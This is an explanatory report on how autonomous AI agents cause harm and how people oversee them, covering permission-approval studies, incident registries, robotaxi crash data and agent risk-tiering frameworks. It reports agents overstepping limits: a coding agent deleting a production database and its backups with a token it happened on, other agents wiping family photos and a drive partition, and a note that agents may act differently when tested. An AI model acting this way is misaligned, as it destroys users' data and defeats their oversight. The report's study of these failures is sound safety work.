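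For the other part of the study, Claude rated the risk and autonomy of 998,481 tool calls, made through the interface for other companies, on a scale from 1 to 10. Anthropic then averaged the scores over groups of similar actions. Most actions were low-risk, while autonomy varied more. Retrieving patients' medical records averaged 4.4 for risk and 3.2 for autonomy, while trading cryptocurrency for profit averaged 2.2 for risk and 7.7 for autonomy. Few groups scored high on both. Among the examples Anthropic listed, hiding code that steals access keys had the highest risk score, 6.0, and an autonomy score of 8.0. Anthropic believes many actions of this kind were security tests.

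A human appeared to be involved in 73% of the calls, with the share falling from 87% on the simplest tasks to 67% on the most complex. Agents with at least one apparent safeguard, such as restricted permissions, made 80% of the calls. Only 0.8% of actions appeared irreversible, but that is still about 8,000 actions in the sample.

These figures are less reassuring than they look. Anthropic sells Claude and used it to rate the calls. Anthropic's checks found that Claude sometimes reported human involvement where there was none, so the company treats its estimates of involvement as upper bounds. A person could also be involved without having read the action before it happened. Claude rated each call separately, so a series of harmless calls that did damage together would have looked safe. Agents that make many calls also carry more weight in the sample, and nearly half of the calls were for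 software engineering, where tests make mistakes unusually easy to find.

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (June 2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions. People made about 70% of the decisions about what to do, but only 20% of the decisions about how to do it. Each instruction from an expert led to about 12 actions, compared with five for a novice. When a session ran into trouble, experts reached a verified success 15% of the time, and novices 4%. The people who delegate most are therefore also the best at recovering from problems. If they acquired their expertise by doing the work themselves, Bainbridge's concern about later generations of operators applies here too.

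### What people catch when an agent asks

The February figures predate a change to Claude Code's default mode. In August, Anthropic began replacing manual approval with "auto mode", in which an automated check reviews each action and blocks risky ones. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users had been approving 97% of permission requests, and that a quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that bypassed those requests.

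A 97% approval rate doesn't show whether people are reading permission requests, since 97% of the requests might be safe. To test this, Anthropic had 1,053 paid professional testers do coding work, and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were in a study, but not what it was measuring. They stopped 13.6% of the dangerous commands, while the automated check stopped 89.0%. The testers stopped only six commands that the check missed, so using both would have stopped 89.6%.

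The testers caught about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Fatigue only partly explains their misses, since they missed most of the dangerous commands even at the start. They were also working in a test environment and might have read more carefully if a mistake could have destroyed their own work. A catch rate alone doesn't show how good the automated check is, because a check that blocked every command would score 100%. At Gusto, a payroll company that uses auto mode, about 10% of sessions included a block, but that figure doesn't show how many of the blocks were necessary.

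People read some requests much more critically than others. Claude Code users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval, compared with 3% of requests for individual actions. Users may reject a plan just because they want to improve it, so the rejection rate doesn't measure how much danger they caught. But a plan shows where a series of actions is heading, which a single command often doesn't, and users see it before the agent has done much that someone might have to undo.

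In Yan's experiment, also from August, 113 people without professional software backgrounds supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the assigned tasks. In one group, every action needed the participant's approval. In another, a model let some actions through and referred the rest to the participant. The third group wrote rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and accessing private information.

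| | Every action | Model-assisted | Rules in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Average requests per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Overreaching actions stopped | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Overreaching actions approved when the system asked | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |

The rules did worst mainly because participants put off deciding. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so most decisions came back to them later. In this group, 148 overreaching actions went ahead. Participants personally approved 133 of them, and "allow" rules let through the other 15. Every action in the private-information category was overreaching, so "never" would have stopped them all without hindering the task, but only 10 of the 35 participants chose it.

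In the model-assisted group, the model referred all seven overreaching actions to the participants, who approved almost half of them, so better detection would not have helped. Cutting the number of requests from 18 to 10 did not make people noticeably stricter. Blocking actions that a deployer never wants is therefore safer than asking a person to approve them.

People may want an assistant to take some actions outside its assigned task. Nearly everyone approved a call to the airport to confirm a flight, which many people would consider helpful. Excluding that call, the approval rates fall to 32%, 40% and 61%, in the same order. But participants in the group with rules also approved 24 of 56 overreaching actions that they had earlier said an assistant should never take.

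The difference between rules and approving every action remained statistically significant after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons, but the difference between rules and model assistance did not. Yan also added participants to the rules group after the initial random assignment, though the original sample gave a similar result. The study took about 11 minutes and did not involve anyone's real money or messages. Its participants stopped far more than Anthropic's testers did, perhaps because they read plain descriptions of actions and weren't coding at the same time.

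### A database deleted in nine seconds

In April 2026, the coding agent Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the production database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses. The founder, Crane, wrote in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that the agent deleted the database and its attached backups with a single request to Railway, the company's cloud provider. The deletion took nine seconds, and Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports that the resulting outage lasted 30 hours.

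According to The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database in 9 seconds”*, the agent found a credential mismatch and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume. It used an access token it had come across, which PocketOS had not realised would allow the deletion. The Verge advises caution about the details because some come from the agent's own account. It also reports that PocketOS eventually recovered the data.

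Monitoring could hardly have worked here. Someone watching the screen would have had nine seconds to read the request, realise that the volume held live data and stop the deletion. Even that might have been too late, because the agent made only one request, and stopping the agent would not necessarily have stopped Railway from carrying it out.

An approval step would have given someone time to think, but not necessarily the information they needed. They would have had to know what the volume contained, what the token allowed and that the backups would disappear too. Reviewing the action afterwards could only have helped with recovery.

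For failures that unfold within seconds, Bainbridge recommended a reliable automatic response, whatever the expense. If that was impossible and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she thought the process should not be built. PocketOS had cheaper options, such as keeping a separate backup or restricting its software's tokens so that they could not delete production data. Railway could also have held every deletion for 24 hours and alerted the customer immediately. The customer would have had a day, rather than nine seconds, to notice and cancel the request, and the agent could have kept working in the meantime.

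## What incident and crash records show about autonomy and harm

Single incidents such as the PocketOS deletion can't show how often autonomous agents cause harm, so researchers have collected hundreds of incidents and sorted them by the system's level of autonomy. These collections describe the harm well but don't include figures for how much the systems were used. Driverless cars are the main exception, because one operator publishes its mileage.

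### The Agent Incident Registry

*The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN et al., 2026) catalogues 487 publicly disclosed events involving AI agents between 2022 and September 2026. It separates realised harm, where somebody suffered a real consequence, from demonstrations that harm was possible. Replit's deletion of a live database counts as realised harm, while a proof that a crafted email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak data counts as a demonstration, because nobody documented a customer who lost any.

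Kumar and colleagues' main analysis covers the 336 records in which a generative AI system itself took the action. Of these, 81 (24%) involved realised harm. They labelled each record with the highest level of autonomy the agent showed in the event. An assistant acts within an exchange the user started, and an approval-gated system needs a person to confirm a consequential action. A semi-autonomous system takes several consequential actions alone within a delegated task, and a fully autonomous one keeps running without a person checking it at the time. Realised harm occurred in 8% of records for assistants, 8% for approval-gated systems, 24% for semi-autonomous systems and 54% for fully autonomous ones.

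Kumar and colleagues say this does not show a strong effect of autonomy, although it looks like one. The table gives the number of records with realised harm out of all records, grouped by how each event became public.

| How the event became public | Assistant | Approval-gated | Semi-autonomous | Fully autonomous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack or attempt in real use | 2 of 3 | 1 of 1 | 24 of 35 | 17 of 17 |
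| Safety failure with no attacker | 4 of 4 | 1 of 1 | 16 of 17 | 13 of 16 |
| Vulnerability disclosed responsibly | 1 of 57 | 0 of 13 | 0 of 74 | 1 of 20 |
| Research demonstration | 0 of 19 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 43 | 1 of 6 |
| All records | 7 of 83 | 2 of 25 | 40 of 169 | 32 of 59 |

Attacks and safety failures usually become public because they have hurt someone. Disclosures and demonstrations almost never involve harm, because a researcher found the weakness first. Attacks and safety failures (the first two rows) make up 8% of the records for assistants, 8% for approval-gated systems, 31% for semi-autonomous systems and 56% for fully autonomous ones. These percentages nearly match the shares of records with realised harm. Security researchers have published many weaknesses in assistants, which lowers the share of assistant records with realised harm without making assistants safer.

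Kumar and colleagues also calculated what the shares would be if every group had the same mix of disclosure routes. Across the full catalogue, the adjusted shares were 42% for assistants, 41% for approval-gated systems, 34% for semi-autonomous systems and 45% for fully autonomous systems. The steep rise disappears, although the approval-gated figure is based on very few cases.

The adjustment doesn't show that autonomy has no effect either. If weaknesses in autonomous agents lead to accidents more often, a larger share of those agents' records will be safety failures. Giving every group the same mix of safety failures and other records then removes a real effect of autonomy along with the reporting bias. To separate the two, Kumar and colleagues would need to know how many agents of each kind were in use and how much work they did.

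Successful supervision is also mostly missing from the registry, because usually nobody writes about it when an employee rejects a dangerous request. An approval step could therefore prevent nearly all harm and still look useless in the few cases that become public.

The overall share with realised harm, 24%, depends heavily on who publishes. It rises to 31% without the largest source, a single independent research site, and to 40% without the ten largest. The choice of what to count matters even more. *Rogue AI agents spark calls for jail time* (Mawson, 2026) reports that the Vienna Agentic Incidents Database listed only 30 incidents since 2022. One person made or settled the registry's original labels, and a second reviewer could see those labels while checking them, so there is no measure of how often independent coders would agree. Kumar and colleagues declare a conflict of interest because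 their employer sells agent-security products.

The registry is more useful for showing what can go wrong. It lists 92 safety failures that involved no attacker, 87 of which caused real harm. All 1,054 cases in InjecAgent, a test of agent security, involve an attacker's hidden instructions, so an agent could pass them all and still delete a customer's files by mistake.

### How failures differ at low and high autonomy

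Wang, Zhu and colleagues analysed 695 incidents from two general databases of AI incidents. They classed 453 as low autonomy, meaning the user took part in everything the system did. In the other 242, the system led the work, while people delegated it, approved proposals or observed the results. They derived 12 types of failure from the incidents, and all 12 occurred at both levels of autonomy.

The table shows seven of the types. An incident can belong to several, and the percentages are shares of all incidents at that level.

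| Type of failure | Low autonomy | High autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| The system goes beyond what the user delegated | 170 (38%) | 91 (38%) |
| Users can't tell where information came from | 184 (41%) | 40 (17%) |
| Nobody notices an error before it has effects | 114 (25%) | 38 (16%) |
| Nobody has time to intervene | 6 (1%) | 54 (22%) |
| Permissions outlast or outgrow their purpose | 16 (4%) | 28 (12%) |
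| Nobody can repair the damage | 22 (5%) | 20 (8%) |
| The user becomes unhealthily dependent | 49 (11%) | 5 (2%) |

The largest difference is in the time available to intervene, which is consistent with the nine-second deletion at PocketOS. Wang, Zhu and colleagues draw no conclusions from the sizes of these differences, because the databases record what journalists and others reported. For example, chatbots have many more users than autonomous agents, and a death linked to a chatbot attracts wide coverage.

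The records mainly show that the same type of failure takes a different form at high autonomy. One difference is who suffers. When a chatbot misleads someone, that person is often the one who acts on the false belief. But when an agent explored a gym's booking system for its user, it removed another member from a waiting list and could not restore the place. That member had no connection with the agent or its user.

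People can also see less of what a more autonomous system is doing. A chatbot's mistake appears on the screen, even if the reader doesn't recognise it. Someone who asked Claude Cowork, an agent for office tasks, to tidy a desktop could not see which files it was removing until a folder with about 15 years of family photographs had disappeared.

Damage from an AI system's actions is also often harder to undo than damage from its statements. A company can correct or withdraw a false statement, though this sometimes fails. Microsoft Copilot, for example, repeated false accusations against a German journalist three days after their removal. An action may destroy what is needed to reverse it. Google's coding agent Antigravity deleted a whole drive partition with a command that bypassed the recycle bin, and attempts to recover the files largely failed.

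Wang, Zhu and colleagues conclude that lowering a deployment's autonomy changes how it fails but not whether it fails. The incidents support only the claim about how it fails. A large enough database would still contain all 12 types of failure even if a precaution had prevented 90% of failures, so finding every type at both levels of autonomy does not show how common they are at each.

The result also partly follows from the method, because Wang, Zhu and colleagues developed their categories from a collection in which two-thirds of incidents had low autonomy. They acknowledge that starting from autonomous agents might have produced different categories. The high-autonomy incidents are mostly more recent, so some differences may come from newer products rather than from autonomy. Wang, Zhu and colleagues also checked 280 of the 2,775 records that their search had passed over and found 23 that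 belonged in the study, which suggests that the collection is missing about 230 in all.

### Whether anyone stops a harmful system

In *The Law of Stop*, Perez (2026) examined whether anything had interrupted the harmful system in incidents from the AI Incident Database, one of the two databases that Wang, Zhu and colleagues used. A stop could be an automatic cutoff, a company withdrawing a product, a block by a cloud provider or platform, or an order from a court or government agency. Two AI models, Claude and OpenAI's Codex, independently coded 1,400 incidents, and Perez resolved their disagreements under rules fixed before the final coding. Perez excluded incidents in which AI was incidental to the harm, which left 1,213.

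Nobody stopped the system in 972 of the incidents (80%). That share doesn't measure how many harmful AI systems are impossible to stop, because Perez coded no incident as unstoppable in principle and many harms were over before anyone could interrupt them. The database also lists things that went wrong, so it will contain few cases in which somebody stopped a system before it did harm.

Stops were more common for more autonomous systems. They occurred in 18% of incidents with tools that only return an output, 23% with systems that assist a human decision, and 32% with systems that pursue a goal over several steps under limited supervision. Perez suggests that institutions may be warier of autonomous machines, or that the machines may really be more dangerous, but says the evidence can't distinguish between these explanations.

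The link with autonomy has other plausible explanations. Many of the autonomous systems were vehicles, and some regulators license driverless cars. California suspended Pony.ai's driverless testing permit in 2021, but people who make deepfakes don't need a permit that a regulator could suspend. Perez found that the link became stronger after adjustment for the type of harm, but this adjustment doesn't account for whether a regulator already had the power to act. An autonomous service also often has one operator who can switch it off, while a false image may already have spread across many websites.

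Stopping a system can also cause its incident to enter the database. The Pony.ai entry is titled "California Regulator Suspended Pony.ai's Driverless Testing Permit", so the suspension was the news. If suspensions of driverless cars attract more coverage than withdrawals of obscure software, the database will overstate how often autonomous systems are stopped.

Perez's coding of stops also appears inconsistent. Under the rules, withdrawing a system after the harm is complete does not count as a stop. An incident in which a shopping mall docked its security robots days after one hit a child is therefore coded as having no stop. But Uber's suspension of testing after the death in Tempe is coded as a stop, although that harm was also complete. Only about 38 of the 120 incidents with autonomous systems involved a stop. If Perez reclassified ten of them, the rate would fall from 32% to 23%, the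 same as for systems that assist a human decision. The two models' codes also matched less often for a system's autonomy than for what had stopped it.

Perez then looked at incidents in which stopping the system was possible but no one had the means or the authority to do it. The technical means were missing in 30 of 35 cases involving autonomous systems, compared with 71 of 538 involving tools that only return an output. This fits the earlier finding about the time to intervene, since legal authority helps little when an action takes seconds. But only six of the 30 cases involved software agents, and most of the others involved vehicles and robots.

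### Driverless cars and miles driven

None of these collections can show whether a more autonomous system does more harm for the same amount of use. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) illustrates how the trend in driverless-car incidents can look different when miles driven are taken into account. The number of incidents per month barely changed between 2014 and 2025, but the rate per million autonomous miles appeared to fall over the four years with mileage data. Neither trend was clearly different from zero, and the rate compares incidents from several places with miles driven only in California.

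Waymo, which operates robotaxis in several American cities, publishes the miles its cars travel with no human driver. The cars are at SAE level 4, so they do all the driving within a limited domain. A car can send remote staff a request for help interpreting an unusual situation, but nobody supervises from behind the wheel.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an independent nonprofit, used this mileage to compare driverless cars with human drivers, and summarised the comparison in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). Crash rates based on all reported crashes were not comparable, because until 2025 federal rules required operators of driverless cars to report even a scraped undercarriage, while human drivers report only about half of all crashes to the police. The researchers therefore kept only the crashes they judged a reasonable person would have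 reported, which were 22% of 736 crashes from 2021 to 2024.

Waymo's cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless miles, or 1.28 per million miles. This was 68% lower than the rate of 4.06 for human drivers in the same places and years, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). The 95% confidence interval for the reduction is roughly 60% to 76%, which accounts for chance variation in the 64 crashes but not for any errors in judging which crashes to keep. Injury crashes were 81% less frequent, and single-vehicle crashes were 85% less frequent.

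Waymo's own comparison covers many more miles, 271.3 million by June 2026. It uses methods the company's researchers have published in peer-reviewed papers, the latest covering 56.7 million miles. The counts below follow from the percentages and differences Waymo publishes. The intervals account only for chance variation in Waymo's crashes and treat the human rate as exact.

| Outcome | Waymo crashes | Expected from human drivers | Difference | 95% interval |
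|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% fewer | 85% to 99% fewer |
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% fewer | 79% to 85% fewer |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% fewer | 77% to 85% fewer |

These outcomes include injuries to anyone in the crash, not just people in the Waymo car. Crashes that injured pedestrians were 93% less frequent, those that injured cyclists 86% less, and those that injured motorcyclists 82% less.

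The reduction varies greatly with the kind of crash. Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, where human drivers would have had about 404. They had 88 rear-end injury crashes, compared with an expected 169, and the Waymo car was probably in front in most of these. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that IIHS found Waymo's cars rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did, and were rear-ended 40% less often. A driving system has more control over whether it hits the car ahead than over whether the car behind hits it.

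### Disputes over the human benchmark

Streetsblog USA (2026) objects that comparing Waymo with the average human driver sets the standard much too low, because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone. Sober, attentive drivers would be harder for Waymo to outperform, but nobody knows how many miles they drive, so nobody can calculate their crash rate. The average driver is the right comparison for estimating how road safety would change if robotaxis replaced ordinary trips, but a weaker standard for deciding how safe a company should have to make its cars.

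Waymo's cars are also newer than most. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a study of insurance claims over 25.3 million Waymo miles.

The study, by the reinsurer Swiss Re with Waymo, found that Waymo's cars had 88% fewer property-damage claims and 92% fewer bodily-injury claims than the whole driving population. The reductions were 86% and 90% when compared with human drivers in recent models with modern safety features, so newer vehicles explain very little of the gap.

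Waymo also raises the injury-crash rate for human drivers, because it assumes that 32% of these crashes are never reported to the police. Without that correction, Waymo's cars would still have about 74% fewer injury crashes than human drivers. Waymo doesn't apply the correction to its figures for serious injuries and airbag deployments.

Location makes a larger difference. IIHS found that Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than human drivers' in Phoenix and 71% lower in Los Angeles, but only 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 4% higher, though the sample was small. Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes in San Francisco, but its figure covers a longer period and measures a different outcome. Streetsblog USA notes that the smaller gap in IIHS's figures may reflect inconsistent rules about which crashes must be reported to the police. If San Francisco's police record fewer minor crashes,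 for example, human drivers there will look safer than they are.

Critics also say that Waymo's cars have easier roads. According to Quartz (2026), analysts caution that the cars travel only on urban roads that the company has mapped in advance. Waymo's comparison leaves out freeways for both its cars and human drivers, and its human benchmark gives more weight to the parts of each city where Waymo drives most, so the choice of roads doesn't in itself make the comparison unfair. But the results can't be applied to freeways, or to driving in snow, because the cities compared have no appreciable snow. The benchmark also doesn't adjust for the time of day, although crash rates are generally higher late at night.

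Robotaxis often crash with nobody inside, which lowers their injury counts. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, compared the severity of driverless and human crashes from 2021 to 2024 and found that about half of the driverless cars were empty. Somebody was hurt in 28% of the driverless crashes and 66% of the human ones. When Jang counted only occupied driverless cars, the driverless injury rate rose to 44%, so empty cars accounted for about 42% of the gap. Waymo replies that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and crashes with an airbag deployment fell by the same 82% as injury crashes.

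Even with a lower crash rate per mile, total crashes could rise if robotaxis led to much more driving. At 18% of the human rate, Waymo's cars would have to travel more than five miles for every human mile they replaced before injury crashes increased. That is unlikely for a taxi service, even one that draws some passengers from buses and trains.

### Fatal crashes, recalls and other operators

Fatal crashes are too rare for a firm comparison, and Waymo does not report them separately. If human drivers were involved in one fatal crash per 100 million miles, an equally safe fleet would average 2.7 fatal crashes over 271 million miles and would have a 7% chance of having none. Having no fatal crashes over that distance would therefore be encouraging but not conclusive.

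Waymo has also simulated how its own system would have handled real fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. The system avoided all of them when it replaced the driver who started the crash, and 82% of them when it replaced the other driver. Because the simulation covers crashes that human drivers caused, it can't reveal fatal mistakes that only a computer would make.

Recalls can reveal dangerous mistakes that crash rates miss. In December 2025, Waymo issued a software recall after its cars had driven past stopped school buses. Illegally passing a school bus endangers children, but it doesn't appear in a crash rate unless the car hits someone. Because many cars run the same software, a fault can also affect a whole fleet, unlike one person's bad habit. Even if the average crash rate is low, there can be a small risk that a single update causes many crashes.

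Other operators disclose much less than Waymo. IIHS counted 50 police-reportable crashes involving Cruise's cars, 10 involving Zoox's and 10 involving other companies' cars. It could not calculate crash rates because the companies had not published their mileage. A company with a good record has more reason to publish, so Waymo's results may not be typical of driverless cars.

Jang partly made up for the missing mileage by comparing how often driverless cars rear-end other vehicles with how often they are rear-ended. Every rear-end crash has a striking vehicle and a struck one, so human drivers as a group strike about as often as they are struck. Driverless cars struck another vehicle about 12 times for every 100 times they were struck (95% interval 5 to 23). With Waymo excluded, the figure was 14, but the interval ran from 0 to 45. The method assumes that a car's chance of being struck depends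 on how much it drives, so driverless cars will look better than they are if they brake abruptly and other drivers run into them. For Waymo, IIHS's mileage-based results imply a similar figure of about 15, which supports Jang's estimate. Neither figure shows how often the other operators' cars crash.

Waymo's record compares driverless cars with human drivers, not with the same cars under supervision. Of Waymo's 89 police-reportable crashes in the IIHS study, 25 happened while a person was supervising, but IIHS gave no crash rate for supervised driving. The figures therefore show that the unsupervised system crashes less than people do, but not how much a supervisor would raise or lower its crash rate.

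### What comparable records for software agents would need

Software agents have no record equivalent to Waymo's mileage. Anthropic's sample of nearly a million tool calls shows how people use agents, but it contains estimates of risk, not counts of actual harm. A useful record would count completed tasks, actions and hours of operation separately for each level of autonomy. Miles are a fairly natural unit for driving, but an agent's actions range from reading a file to deleting a database, so the record would also have to separate reading from changing, and reversible changes from permanent ones.

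The comparison would also need matched tasks. Deployers tend to give autonomous agents either easy work, because they trust the agent with it, or hard work, because the newest agents are the most capable. A shop could avoid this problem by randomly assigning refund claims to employees, to an agent that needs an employee's approval for each payment, and to the same agent working alone. It would then count wrong payments the same way in each group.

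Such a trial is practical for common mistakes. Suppose employees make a harmful mistake in 0.3% of claims and the agent alone in 0.2%. If the shop split one month's 40,000 claims evenly between them, it would expect 60 harmful mistakes from employees and 40 from the agent. If both had the same mistake rate, chance would produce a gap that large about one time in 20. After two months the expected counts would be 120 and 80, a gap chance would produce only about one time in 200.

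The shop would have to wait about two years to expect a single case of a disaster that happens once in a million claims. Only records pooled from many deployers could measure that risk, and companies whose agents have done badly are unlikely to share theirs voluntarily. The United States requires companies to report driverless-car crashes, which is why IIHS could count those of Cruise and Zoox. But the federal order does not require companies to report their miles. If a rule for software agents similarly left out how much the agents are used, it would produce more incident reports but not the data needed to calculate incident rates.

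The reports would also need standard fields. Wang, Zhu and colleagues found that neither of their databases records an agent's autonomy, how many actions it had taken since a person was last involved, whether there was an approval step, who was harmed or whether anyone could undo the harm. Free-text accounts are a poor substitute because the operator writes them. Jang had an AI model read the operators' descriptions of 26 crashes in which the recorded points of contact showed that the driverless car had struck the other vehicle. Even when told to rely only on the points of contact, the model identified the driverless car as the striking vehicle in only seven of them.

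## How the risk of a particular deployment is assessed

Without such records, a deployer has to judge an agent mostly by its design, its access and its behaviour in tests. The assessment begins with describing the task and ends with watching the first live cases, and the deployer repeats parts of it whenever something changes.

### The steps of an assessment

The deployer first describes the task and its setting. For the refund agent, this means recording how many claims arrive, who makes them, and what happens to a claim that nobody decides. The deployer also asks whether the shop needs an agent. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with American, British, Canadian and New Zealand cybersecurity agencies, suggests considering whether to reduce or eliminate a repetitive process instead. For example, the shop could pay every claim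 under $10 without reviewing it.

The deployer should next set access and autonomy separately for each kind of action. Bilal and colleagues distinguish permission to propose a change from permission to carry it out. The shop already makes this distinction for refunds above $100. The list of access must match what the agent's credentials actually allow. PocketOS, for example, lost its database through a token that the company didn't know could delete anything.

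The deployer then lists the possible failures and notes, for each one, who would suffer, how often it might happen and how bad it would be. The table gives an example for 40,000 claims a month, with invented figures.

| Failure | Who is harmed | Cases a month | Average loss | Expected harm a month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pays an invalid claim and the shop can't recover the money | Shop | 80 | $50 | $4,000 |
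| Refuses a valid claim and the customer gives up | Customer | 100 | $40 | $4,000 |
| Sends one customer's details to another | Customer | 0.4 | $1,000 | $400 |
| Pays the same orders repeatedly all night | Shop | 1 in 60 | $60,000 | $1,000 |

An assessment that counted only the shop's own losses would miss nearly half of this harm. Tests can give reasonable estimates for the first two rows, but the figures for the rare failures are guesses. If the overnight fault were ten times as likely, it would be the largest item in the table.

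Safeguards should address the specific ways a deployment can fail. A rule in the payment tool that allows one refund per order would stop the overnight fault, and an easy appeal to an employee would help customers with valid claims. Neither safeguard requires a person to approve payments. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend human approval for actions where a mistake would be costly, and say that the people who design or operate the system should decide which actions need it. An agent that misjudges a claim may also fail to recognize that it needs help, so it shouldn't be the one to decide.

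The shop can then test the agent on old claims, in a copy of its systems where no money moves. The same guidance recommends testing at different levels of autonomy and with different tools, and warns that agents may behave differently when they are being tested. That possibility is one reason to start live use narrowly, then expand or reduce the agent's access and autonomy based on the results.

Suppose the shop starts with a pilot of 1,000 claims of up to $20 each and expects ten wrong payments. If it sees 20, its estimate was almost certainly too low, because if the estimate were right, 20 or more would occur by chance less than 1% of the time. But a privacy failure that happens once in 100,000 claims has only a 1% chance of appearing in the pilot, so the shop has to keep monitoring the agent after it passes. It also needs to reassess the risk when the model, tools, instructions or spending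 limit change, or when the people using the system change, for example when fraudsters have learned what the agent accepts.

### Risk tiering with TrustX ARC

A company with hundreds of agents can't examine them all this closely. Risk tiering sorts the agents into a few classes, each with its own set of safeguards. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026), published in July by the Responsible AI Institute, describes a scheme with three tiers.

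The assessor describes the agent by choosing one of seven agent types and completing a checklist of properties, such as whether the agent has a goal and can affect its environment. The agent's tier depends only on its level of autonomy, using Feng and colleagues' five levels, and on twelve dimensions of risk, each scored from 1 (low) to 3 (high). Another checklist, on matters such as personal data and financial transactions, affects only which safeguards the scheme recommends.

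The rules for combining the scores are:

- **Tier 1, low risk:** every dimension scores 1 and the average is below 1.5.
- **Tier 2, medium risk:** the highest score is 2, or the average is at least 1.5. Autonomy levels 3 and 4 also raise a borderline case to this tier.
- **Tier 3, high risk:** any dimension scores 3, or the agent is at autonomy level 5.

Tier 1 safeguards include documentation and audit logs. Tier 2 safeguards include a kill switch and closer monitoring. Tier 3 safeguards include outside validation, reporting to regulators, and perhaps approval by the company's board.

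Under Liu and colleagues' rules, the average score never determines an agent's tier, although they say it separates low from medium risk. An average of 1.5 requires at least one score of 2 or 3, which already puts the agent in Tier 2 or Tier 3. The tier therefore depends only on the highest score and the autonomy level. This largely fits their view that no number of low-risk properties should offset a high-risk one.

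It also makes the top tier very large. Of the 531,441 possible sets of scores, one leads to Tier 1, 4,095 lead to Tier 2 and the rest, about 99%, lead to Tier 3. Real agents aren't spread evenly over these combinations, but four of the paper's seven illustrative profiles are also in Tier 3 and none are in Tier 1. Even a tool that only suggests code to a programmer is in Tier 2, although, according to another part of the paper, such tools should be in Tier 1.

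Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the scheme may seem too restrictive, but argue that identifying high-risk properties early gives developers time to build protections. That is reasonable if Tier 3 leads to a closer look, but if almost every agent requires a board meeting, the board will probably start approving agents without much scrutiny.

### The refund agent before and after it can pay

Suppose the refund agent drafts a decision on each claim, and an employee checks the draft and makes the payment. Later, the shop lets the agent pay all refunds on its own, and the supervisor only gets a weekly list of them. The table shows ARC's rubric applied to both arrangements.

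| Dimension | Drafts refunds | Issues refunds alone | Basis for the scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | 1 | 3 | Nobody now checks a payment as it happens |
| Action authority | 1 | 3 | Advice becomes payment |
| System reach | 2 | 3 | Adds an outside payment provider |
| Blast radius | 1 | 3 | Acts directly on the public |
| Reversibility | 1 | 2 | Some payments are unrecoverable |
| Data egress paths | 1 | 2 | Sends messages and payment requests |
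| Data sensitivity | 2 | 2 | Same customer records |
| Persistence | 2 | 2 | Remembers a claim until it closes |
| Decision scope | 1 | 1 | Decides individual claims |
| Temporal coupling | 1 | 1 | Claims are separate |
| Control authority | 1 | 1 | Directs no other agents |
| Aggregation risk | 1 | 1 | Doesn't combine customers' data |
| **Average** | **1.25** | **2.00** | |
| **Autonomy level** | **2** | **5** | |
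| **Tier** | **2** | **3** | |

Six of the twelve scores rise, and the rest stay the same. System reach and data egress rise because the agent has new access, regardless of how it is supervised. If an employee had to approve every payment before the agent sent it, the autonomy score would return to 1, but the connection to an outside provider would still put the agent in Tier 3. The shop therefore can't use the tier to decide whether an approval step is worth having.

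Some of the scores are debatable. ARC scores regulated data as 3, and many countries regulate personal data such as customers' names and addresses. An assessor who gave the data a 3 for that reason would put the drafting agent in Tier 3 as well, so moving to unsupervised payment would not change the tier. Liu and colleagues also seem to depart from their own rubric. The rubric gives 3 for full authority to execute transactions, but their profile of a transaction agent, which makes purchases and payments, scores 1 for action authority and ends up in Tier 2.

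The scores also leave out the agent's error rate, so an agent that gets one claim in ten wrong receives the same scores as one that gets one in 1,000 wrong. Raising the refund limit or handling ten times as many claims may not change the scores either. ARC is therefore better suited to choosing which agents to assess in detail than to estimating expected harm.

Liu and colleagues acknowledge that different users may score the same agent differently and that the result reflects only the time of the assessment. They don't report how often assessors agree, or whether agents in higher tiers go on to cause more harm.

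### Reading the program without running it

In *Measuring AI agent autonomy*, Cihon, Stein and colleagues (2025) score the program that surrounds the model. They developed the method for AutoGen, an open-source framework for building agents, and three researchers used it to rate ten AutoGen applications. Scoring the program avoids relying on a questionnaire, in which assessors may describe the agent they meant to build rather than the one they built.

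The method assesses impact and oversight. Impact covers the actions the agent can take and the environment it runs in. Oversight covers how the program coordinates its agents, when it consults a person, and what people can see of its work. Each attribute has three levels, and the table shows the lowest and highest. Fleiss' kappa measures agreement between raters, and is 1 when they agree perfectly and 0 when they agree only as often as they would by chance.

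| Attribute | Lowest autonomy | Highest autonomy | Applications at highest | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions | Conversation only | Can run any code | 8 of 10 | 0.30 |
| Environment | Limited internet and computing | Internet and the host machine | 7 of 10 | 0.60 |
| Orchestration | Fixed sequence | No limit on interactions | 3 of 10 | 0.67 |
| Human involvement | Always consults the user | Never consults the user | 7 of 10 | 0.65 |
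| Observability | Dashboard or explanations | No logs | 0 of 10 | 0.47 |

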